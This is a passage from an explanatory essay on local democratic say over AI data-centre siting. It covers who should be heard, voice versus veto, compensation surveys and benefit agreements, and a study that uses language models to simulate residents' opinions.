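| Proportional to stake | Large say | Large say | Tiny say | Small say | Large say |
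| Membership of the county | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Uses AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pays the utility | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If one neighbour of a data centre uses AI and another does not, their claims to a say differ only if using AI is itself the test. That test is hard to defend, because it would give a say to an AI user in another state while denying one to a non-user who lives 400 metres from the generators. The neighbour who uses AI may gain slightly more from the project, but the gain from one more data centre is tiny compared with the effect of living beside it.

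The table gives a less clear result for the ratepayer, who has a good claim to a say over the utility's costs but little claim to one over the zoning. A single vote on the whole project would give the ratepayer either too much influence or none. The landowner has a good claim under almost every principle, but so do the neighbours, so a landowner who wants to decide alone has to rely on Nozick's argument from property rights.

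These answers cover who should take part but not how much power they should have, so a person with a good claim to speak may still have no claim to a veto.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Supporters of data centres often point out that opponents use the internet too. This is true of nearly everyone, and people who do not use AI still rely on data centres when they use services such as messaging apps. Many people seem not to realise this. In Reach3 Insights' survey, 71 per cent knew that AI needs data centres, but only 49 per cent knew this of cloud storage, 41 per cent of social media, 40 per cent of streaming films and 29 per cent of messaging apps.

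Using online services does not make a protest against a data centre unjustified. People who use sewers can object to a sewage works beside a school, and people who fly can object to a runway at the end of their street. If using a service removed the right to object to where companies build its facilities, almost nobody could object to a road, a power station or a landfill. Noise from a data centre is also equally loud for neighbours who stream films and those who do not.

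The charge is fairer against someone who wants the benefits of data centres but wants them all built near other people. Critics call this attitude NIMBY, short for "not in my back yard". Such a person does not have to welcome the next proposal, but should be able to name conditions under which a data centre would be acceptable, and should accept one near their own home on the same conditions. A resident who says data centres belong in industrial areas, away from houses, can pass this test.

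Opponents can also be consistent by accepting less from AI services. Reach3 found that 72 per cent of people would put up with slower and less advanced AI services to reduce the pressure on local energy, water and infrastructure. Respondents gave up nothing by saying this, so some might change their minds if their favourite tools got worse. But the result suggests that many users see a trade-off and would not always choose more AI.

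People who do not use AI have a better answer to the charge when a campus would only train AI models, but that is not a reason to give them extra votes.

### Whether non-users would be deciding for users

The opposite complaint is that people who do not want AI should not decide whether others can have it. The democratic theorist Robert Dahl thought that people had no claim to take part in a decision that did not significantly affect them. Frazer sets out this view and several replies to it in *Including the Unaffected*.

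Goodin replies that unaffected people do no harm, because they have no reason to prefer either side and will vote at random. If 1,000 of them tossed coins, they would usually split evenly to within 30 votes or so. That could still change a close result, though people with no interest in a question are more likely to stay at home. Frazer goes further and argues that unaffected people can improve a decision. We expect judges and jurors to have nothing at stake in a case, since this makes it easier to be fair. But he thinks unaffected people should take part only if the people affected agree to include them.

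Few of the non-users in these disputes are impartial outsiders in Frazer's sense, with no interests in the matter and no existing preference about it. A resister who thinks AI is harmful already has a strong preference, and a neighbour who does not use AI has the same interests at stake as any other neighbour. Non-users therefore can't claim a special right to decide on the grounds that they are neutral. The neighbours among them still have a claim to be heard, because the project affects them.

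The complaint is also wrong about most local decisions. When Monterey Park voters banned data centres, they did not stop anyone in the city from using a chatbot. A company can usually serve the same customers from another site. If every county refused, users would eventually notice, but cancellations have so far affected only a small share of planned projects.

A national halt on construction, such as the one Senator Sanders has proposed, would be different because it could limit what AI users get. Non-users would still be entitled to vote for the politicians who decide on it, just as people who do not drive can vote on road spending. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures, non-users are only about a fifth of American adults, so any majority against data centres must include many people who use AI.

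### The site and the technology

Much of the confusion about non-users comes from treating two kinds of objection as one. Some objections are to the site, such as that the building would be too loud, use too much water or raise local bills. Others are to the technology, such as that companies are developing AI too fast or that employers should not use it to choose whom to hire. A person can hold either view without the other. Taylor Logsdon, for example, is suing over the noise in Southaven but said she was not against AI.

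People have a claim to be heard about a site if they live nearby, are subject to the local government, have a large stake in the decision or pay the bills. These reasons apply equally to people who use AI and people who do not. They do not support a claim by a non-user who lives on the other side of the country and has never seen the site.

That distant non-user may still have a good claim to be heard about the technology. If AI helps decide who gets a job or a loan, the all-affected principle gives applicants a say as well as the companies that buy the software. The proportional principle gives more power to people whose work or health care depends on the outcome. Territorial membership suggests deciding at the national level, where the government can make laws on AI for the whole country. Restricting the decision to users would exclude a person rejected by an employer's software, who may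 have more at stake than someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday.

Mushkani and colleagues suggest local AI councils and public audits, and argue that people should help set the aims of AI systems as well as being able to challenge individual decisions. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) rank ways of making decisions about AI by how much power they transfer to the public. At the lowest level, a company or government decides alone. Higher up, it asks a representative group of the public for advice, and at higher levels still the group's decision is binding. In one early experiment, the AI company Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI model, and later used one of the group's clauses to train a model it released. A group chosen in this way can include non-users in proportion to their numbers.

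These methods are still rare, so people who are worried about AI may use a zoning hearing because it is the only place where an official has to listen to them. Nikki Lee described Tucson's vote on Project Blue in similar terms. In Annenberg's survey, 68 per cent of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Those who think so have good reason to look for another way to influence AI, and there is nothing wrong with raising that view at a hearing.

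But a county board has little power to act on that worry. Its members cannot tell a hospital how to use AI or set safety rules for a model, and they may not have the legal power to refuse a building because of what its computers will do. Refusing a data centre spares the neighbours its noise, but the company can still train the same model somewhere else, and residents who fear AI will have no more influence over it than before.

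## How far a local say should reach: voice, payment or veto

A say in where a data centre goes can mean speaking at a hearing, bargaining over conditions, receiving money or vetoing the project. People who agree that neighbours deserve a say often disagree about which of these it should include.

### Speaking, bargaining, payment and refusal

| Form of say | What residents can do | Its main limit | Example |
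|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Speak or write before the decision | Officials may ignore them | The 27-hour hearing on the Digital Gateway |
| Bargaining | Get limits on noise, water or size | The project usually goes ahead | Air cooling at Project Blue |
| Payment | Receive money for putting up with the effects | A low offer may exploit people who need money | The offer to Aeta farmers at New Clark City |
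| Refusal | Stop the project on that site | The developer may appeal or go elsewhere | The ban in Monterey Park |

Residents can bargain much better if they can refuse a project than if they can only speak about it. A developer might make $50 million more on one site than on its next-best site, while residents there would suffer $20 million worth of harm. If they can refuse, any payment between $20 million and $50 million leaves both sides better off than a refusal would. If they can only speak, the developer can build and pay nothing. If the harm is instead worth $70 million, no payment suits both sides, and a refusal prevents a project that would harm residents more than it would benefit the developer.

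Developers facing a possible refusal have offered large concessions. After a backlash in Pinal County, Arizona, the developer of the $33 billion La Osa project cut it from 59 buildings to 11, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data center developer cuts 80% of massive Arizona project after backlash* (2026). In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, developers offered to shrink a campus by 74 to 85 per cent if the township's three supervisors approved the new plan quickly. The township's decision ended both plans, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Such cuts are less generous than they look if a developer inflates its first proposal because it expects to bargain.

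A local refusal also has less force if a developer or government can override it. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township agreed to a settlement that let them build (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*). In *The AI curse*, the law professor Stephen Holmes describes local permission as one of the last forms of leverage ordinary citizens have over the AI industry. But he warns that it lasts "only so long as it must be asked for", since governments can take land, override local zoning or use emergency powers over the grid.

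### Where refused projects go

The example of the $50 million site includes only the developer and its neighbours, but a refusal can also affect the company's customers and the people who live near the next site. Holly Buck, who teaches environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, warns against proposals that "send burdens elsewhere" in a passage quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. She argues that industries tend to move environmental harm to places with weaker government and cheaper labour.

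The developer Tract changed sites after a local dispute in Arizona. It had applied to rezone about 1,000 acres of county land for as many as 30 buildings, according to ABC15's *$14 billion West Valley data center project request withdrawn*. The site bordered the cities of Goodyear and Buckeye. Both opposed the plan, but neither had a veto because the decision belonged to Maricopa County, according to YourValley's *Developer pulls Goodyear-area data center application*. Tract withdrew the application, then bought another site in Buckeye and thanked the mayor and council for their "engagement and partnership", Data Center Dynamics reported.

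Tract moved from a site where Buckeye could only object to one where the city could set terms, so it did not move to a place less able to resist. The city's terms limited the project's water use. Some residents were still unhappy, and one started a petition over water, according to InBuckeye (2026). A city can therefore agree to a project without the agreement of everyone who will live near it.

One case cannot show what usually happens. Miklian notes that researchers would have to follow developers' later proposals to find out which communities end up with refused projects, and nobody has yet done this nationally. Buck's worry is still reasonable, because it is easier to build in a town with few staff and no money for lawyers.

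Taking the veto away from richer towns would not protect poorer ones, because it would make building easier in both and companies would still have reasons to prefer cheap land. A better remedy is to help the weaker places, for example with state money for independent experts and with minimum standards on noise and water that apply everywhere. A developer who moved to avoid a hostile council would still have to meet those standards.

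Every place might still refuse something the country needs, which was the British government's reason for overruling the council at Iver. Local governments are also badly placed to judge the combined effect of many projects. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council told OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) that local governments are "really the only ones who can turn down a data center ...", but that they assess one as they would a Walmart. A state or regional authority could compare sites across several counties and choose the one where a data centre would do the least harm.

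### Who speaks at hearings

Critics of local control also argue that the people who attend hearings do not represent the community. The best-known evidence comes from housing. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2018), Einstein, Palmer and Glick read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. They identified 3,123 people who commented on proposals to build more than one home, and matched 83 per cent of them to the voter register.

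| | People who commented | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| Share of elections in which they voted | 50% | 27% |

Einstein and colleagues checked home ownership in only one town, Arlington, where renters were 39 per cent of residents but only 22 per cent of speakers. Across all the towns, 63 per cent of comments opposed the housing and about 15 per cent supported it. Yet 56 per cent of voters in the same places had voted in 2010 to keep a state law that helps developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. Einstein and colleagues attribute the gap partly to who has a reason to attend meetings. A new block of flats has obvious drawbacks for its neighbours, while its benefits are spread thinly across many people, and many of its future occupants do not yet live in the town.

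Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 speakers at council meetings in 115 Californian cities. About one registered voter in 1,000 spoke in a given year. On average, speakers were more than four years older than other voters, and 62 per cent were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46 per cent of other voters. Letting people speak by video or telephone does not seem to make speakers more representative. When cities stopped allowing it after the pandemic, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change.

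People who speak at hearings on data centres may be unusual in other ways, but their opinion of data centres is widely shared, unlike the opinions of those who speak at housing hearings. Voters took the restrictive side in all 42 ballot questions that Miklian studied, and national polls also show majorities against local data centres. Reece, Rauh and Simko (2026), in *Local Community Opposition to Data Centers Is Clear and Growing*, found that residents at local meetings were less supportive than officials discussing the same proposals. The officials' views may therefore be the ones that differ from the public's.

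Who speaks still matters when a council negotiates conditions. Older homeowners may ask for trees and more distance from their houses, while renters might care more about electricity bills. If the speakers don't represent residents as a whole, a council can correct for this by surveying a random sample of residents or putting the main question to a vote.

### What the NIMBY label explains

Some people want things built as long as they are built somewhere else, as the NIMBY label implies. In a choice experiment on nuclear power, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that the prospect of a waste repository nearby made people less willing to accept nuclear energy at all. They interpreted this partly as free-riding, where people accept the advantages of a technology but not its drawbacks.

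Most opponents of data centres seem to object to building them anywhere in the United States, not only near their own homes. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that support for building them anywhere in the country fell from 65 per cent of voters in March 2025 to about 36 per cent in April 2026, when 53 per cent were opposed. In March 2026, Gallup found that 27 per cent of adults favoured one in their own area and 71 per cent did not.

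If everyone who would accept a data centre nearby also supports building them nationally, only about 9 per cent of people (36 minus 27) want them built but not near home, or roughly one opponent in eight. This estimate is rough because the two polls used different samples and questions, but it suggests that NIMBYs in the strict sense are a small minority.

Fortune (2026) reported that only 8 per cent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because few Americans of any opinion live near a data centre, and people usually organise against proposed buildings rather than existing ones.

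The label also doesn't explain why people object to some buildings more than others. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a November 2025 poll that found less support for a local data centre than for a car factory or a warehouse, but more than for a petrochemical plant. Worries about the quality of community life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining people's views. If residents simply disliked any new building nearby, they would not make these distinctions.

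Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) calls voters "data center NIMBYs" but adds that powering the buildings with clean energy overcomes their concerns. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, so it has an interest in that result. If the finding is right, it counts against the label, because clean energy would not move the data centre farther from people's homes, so these voters must have objected partly to the source of the power.

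### How much money people ask for

If neighbours are made worse off so that other people can benefit, one obvious answer is to pay the neighbours. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 American adults and found that 65 per cent opposed a local data centre. The researchers asked the 2,642 who did not support one, including those with no opinion, to imagine a technology company negotiating a one-time tax rebate for all local residents, and then asked how large it would have to be for them to say they supported the project.

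The median answer was $10,000. The researchers calculated that paying this to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies about 24,000 residents. The table shows how many people could have received $10,000 each from the expected tax revenue from three earlier projects.

| Project | Expected public revenue | People it could pay $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Project Blue, first phase | $97 million over ten years | 9,700 in total |
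| xAI in Southaven | $60 million a year by 2028 | 6,000 a year |
| Digital Gateway | $400 million a year | 40,000 a year |

Revenue on the scale of Southaven's would take four years to cover the $240 million, leaving nothing for schools or police during that time. Project Blue's revenue would be far too little to pay everyone in Tucson.

The companies could more easily afford the payments themselves, at least in small places. Paying $10,000 to each of Port Washington's roughly 12,000 residents would cost $120 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the $15 billion campus and about a quarter of what opponents say the city will repay the developer for infrastructure. In a county of 500,000 people, the same payment would cost $5 billion, so a company would have to limit it to those who live nearest. Paying the roughly 10,000 people in the area covered by the Southaven noise lawsuit would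 cost about $100 million, or half a per cent of xAI's planned investment.

A payment at the median would still leave many people opposed. If it won over half of the 83 per cent of the sample who did not already support a local data centre, support would rise from about 17 per cent to nearly 60 per cent, enough to win a vote. But 22 per cent of the non-supporters, or about 18 per cent of all adults, would accept only a payment of more than $1 million. If opinions are spread evenly, the chance that a street of ten adults includes none of these people is about one in seven (0.82 to the power of ten). For 20 adults it is about one in 50. A rule that let any single neighbour refuse would therefore stop almost every data centre near homes, even if the company offered each neighbour $1 million.

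These answers are hypothetical. Some people may have named a high figure to show how strongly they felt, or as an opening bid, and might accept less if a company made a real offer. Others might want more after hearing the noise from a data centre's fans.

The price also rises with income. The median was $10,000 for people in households earning less than $75,000 a year, $25,000 for those earning up to $150,000, and $50,000 for those above that. Poorer people may accept less because they need the money more, not because they suffer less from noise. A company that looked for the cheapest support would therefore build in the poorest places, which is what worries Buck. Basing payments on the harm, such as the number of decibels at each house, would remove that incentive.

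### When an offer of money reduces support

Offering money can also make people less willing to accept a project. Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996), in *The old lady visits your backyard*, studied Switzerland's search for a place to store nuclear waste. About 51 per cent of the residents asked in a possible host community said they would accept the repository. Acceptance fell to about 25 per cent when researchers added an offer of compensation.

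The offer of money lost supporters, though it should only have gained them if people saw it simply as a benefit. Frey and colleagues give two reasons for this. Some residents saw the payment as a bribe and rejected it. For others, the offer weakened public spirit, an effect economists call "crowding out". A person who would have accepted the waste as a duty to the country may feel less of a duty once they are offered money for it.

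Later evidence is more favourable to payment. Bonev and colleagues found that economic incentives reduced free-riding over nuclear waste. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* found that 71 per cent of Swiss people in 2023 agreed that the host region for the planned repository should receive a reward, provided it was not excessive. Frey and colleagues themselves thought that compensation could eventually win a community's support. How and when a government offers the money seems to matter as well as the amount.

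The Swiss result probably applies only partly to data centres. Nuclear waste already exists and has to go somewhere, so accepting it can be a public service. Few people feel a duty to provide a site for a technology company, so there is less public spirit for money to crowd out. But residents could be more likely to suspect a bribe, especially if the offer comes before they have seen the plans or after officials have signed confidentiality agreements. Payment is easier to defend when it is offered as compensation to people who know the likely effects and are free to refuse.

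### Agreements and how to enforce them

A developer can make promises to a whole community instead of paying individuals. A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises local people jobs, money or limits on a project's effects, usually in return for their support. A development agreement, which is between the developer and the local government, often includes similar promises.

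Tract's deal with Buckeye is of the second kind. The developer agreed to limit the site's water use to 2,000 acre-feet a year. An earlier plan for 9,706 homes on the same land would have used an estimated 4,500 acre-feet, according to InBuckeye. Tract also agreed to contribute $15 million towards a motorway interchange and $3.5 million towards a temporary public safety building, AZBEX reported. In return, it can be reimbursed from 20 per cent of the tax revenue the data centres generate over 20 years.

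The two contributions add up to $18.5 million. The company that sold most of the land had bought it for $40 million in 2022 and received more than $136 million from Tract, Data Center Dynamics reported. Its gain of at least $96 million was more than five times the city's share from the two contributions. The city will also collect tax, but the difference suggests that Buckeye could have asked for more.

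The value of such promises depends on who can enforce them. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue over it, so if Tract exceeded the water limit, it would be up to Buckeye to sue. The city would have the most control over any water it supplied itself, because it could read the meter. A resident who had signed the petition would have to persuade the council to enforce the deal, and a council that relied on the tax revenue might be reluctant. A community benefits agreement avoids this problem if a residents' group signs it and can sue, but the group then needs money for lawyers.

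AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* describes community benefits agreements as much weaker than legislation. Each one covers a single project, and a few people may make concessions that the rest of the community never agreed to. The report suggests requiring an agreement as part of a conditional use permit, which officials can revoke if the developer breaks its terms. Losing a permit is a far greater threat than a fine, but a city may hesitate to close a data centre worth billions of dollars. Smaller penalties that rise with each violation, such as the charges Tucson proposed for exceeding Project Blue's water limit, are easier to impose.

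Agreements can change some people's minds. In a poll by the Rainey Center, hearing about community benefits such as local jobs and better infrastructure increased support for data centres by a net 28 percentage points. But the voters heard only the favourable side, and in a real campaign they would also hear about broken promises, such as the unfinished water-recycling plant in Memphis.

### A power to refuse, with limits

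The evidence supports giving local communities more than a right to speak. Officials can ignore what residents say, and residents who cannot refuse a project have little to bargain with. But the power to refuse an ordinary project should belong to an elected council or to the voters, because giving each neighbour a veto would stop nearly every project.

Two groups need more protection than a majority vote gives them. People who would lose their homes or land have a much stronger claim to refuse than people who would lose a view, and Philippine law already recognises that claim for Indigenous communities. Legal limits should also protect people exposed to dangerous pollution, even if most of the town votes to accept the pollution in return for a tax rebate.

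A higher level of government should be able to overrule a local refusal, but only after it has compared other sites and assessed the national costs as well as the benefits. It should also compensate the people who lose out, which would give it a reason to look for a better site.

### Using siting decisions to slow AI

Some opponents want to use the power to refuse data centres to influence AI more broadly. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes data centres as a "proxy" for what citizens think about AI itself. Astra Taylor, a writer and organiser, and Saul Levin, an environmental organiser, defended using local disputes this way in the Guardian in May 2026.

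Their case is mainly about leverage. Taylor told Democracy Now! that she likes the idea of democratic control over AI but that people need some power over the companies to get it. Citizens cannot vote on how OpenAI designs its models, but the company needs data centres, which require land and permission. A data centre is therefore a "chokepoint" where local people can interrupt the industry.

Critics compare fighting data centres site by site to whack-a-mole, because a company that loses one site can try another. In The New Republic's *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*, Taylor replies that the disputes are still valuable because they give people with different politics a place to meet and organise. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) similarly calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have", but not the final goal.

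Buck takes the opposite view in *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, also in Jacobin. She calls a moratorium a "strategic blunder" for the left and thinks it would probably increase the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop. For example, companies that already run large data centres could face fewer new competitors and charge more for scarce computing power. Buck would regulate AI as a public utility, like water or electricity. Taylor also questions how much AI people want in schools and workplaces, which regulating it as a utility would not necessarily settle.

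Schneier and Sanders are more sympathetic to local campaigns but worry that they distract from the power of AI companies. These companies hope to take over much of the work in industries such as software, law and medicine, which would be worth far more to them than any data centre. Schneier and Sanders think the companies would rather argue about construction than about how schools and hospitals use their products, and could withstand losing a significant fraction of their proposals. Demand for large data centres might also fall if smaller models can run on people's own devices. Schneier and Sanders suggest taxing AI computation, limiting corporate money in politics and developing publicly controlled AI, and see opposition to data centres as "just a starting point".

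Local campaigns have made data centres a national issue, and Senator Sanders's bill would tie construction to safeguards on AI. But the bill has not passed, and most of what campaigners have won concerns water, electricity, zoning and subsidies. Schneier and Sanders are right that local opposition has not yet produced many rules about AI, though Taylor is also right that leverage has to come from somewhere.

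Voters in a referendum may reject a data centre for any reason, including fear of AI. Officials deciding on a permit have less freedom, because a refusal based on dislike of AI could lose in court. The case for a local veto rests mainly on local harm, so a county of 24,000 people has a strong claim to decide how much noise it will live with but only a weak claim to decide how quickly the rest of the world gets a technology.

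Bargaining also carries a risk for people who want to slow AI. An interchange or a lower water limit may be a good result for Buckeye, but it does nothing to slow AI, and once the city has given its permission it has little left to bargain with. Holmes hopes citizens will use their permission to demand a public share of the wealth that automation creates. A county can negotiate a small part of that through local taxes, but the rest would need national law.

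### Asking language models instead of residents

Developers usually hear from the public late, and polls are expensive. In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) propose a cheaper way to learn earlier what residents might think. They ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to answer a survey as if it were a local person.

They first used census data to create 1,000 imaginary residents, or "agents", for a county, with realistic combinations of traits such as age, income, job and housing. The model then received a description of the county and a proposed 100 MW data centre, and answered 13 questions as each agent. A full run covering two counties and three models cost about $36.

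| Agents' overall view, using OpenAI's GPT-5 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor County, Texas | 44% | 2% |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | 10% | 15% |

Most of the other agents were neutral. Their main concerns were water and utility bills, as in many surveys of real people. But the answers depended on which model the researchers used. In Taylor County, 91 per cent of the agents run by Alibaba's Qwen expected positive economic effects, compared with 20 per cent of those run by GPT-5. Forty per cent of the GPT-5 agents distrusted the government's ability to regulate the project, while almost none of the Qwen agents did. The imaginary residents had the same characteristics in both cases, so the differences came from the models.

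Wu and colleagues describe a way to correct for such errors but did not have the money to do it. They would compare the agents' answers with a small set of real polls and use the size of the errors to put a margin around later results. If the margin were 20 points, a finding of 44 per cent support would mean anything from 24 to 64 per cent. Without this comparison, nobody knows how far the percentages are from what residents of either county think.

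They compared the results informally with a 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, in which 44 per cent of voters supported a nearby data centre and 42 per cent opposed it. TechRadar reported that by August 2026, Heatmap's polling found 75 per cent opposed. A model trained before such a change may keep producing the old result unless someone gives it a newer poll of real people.

Even an accurate model would miss much of what residents contribute. Neighbours of the Digital Gateway told the court about a family's well, a pair of polo horses and a boy who depended on an outdoor pool, none of which appears in census data. The agents' profiles also don't include whether a person uses AI. The developer's description of the project shapes the agents' answers, whereas residents can question that description and find out what it omits.

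Wu and colleagues accept that the agents may not be a substitute for real voices, and present the method as an early screening tool. It could help a developer notice a likely concern about water before choosing a cooling system. But they also suggest using it to help select sites, and a company could then look for places where it expected the least resistance. The method gives residents no power, because an agent cannot refuse a project, negotiate a noise limit or accept $10,000 on behalf of the person it imitates.
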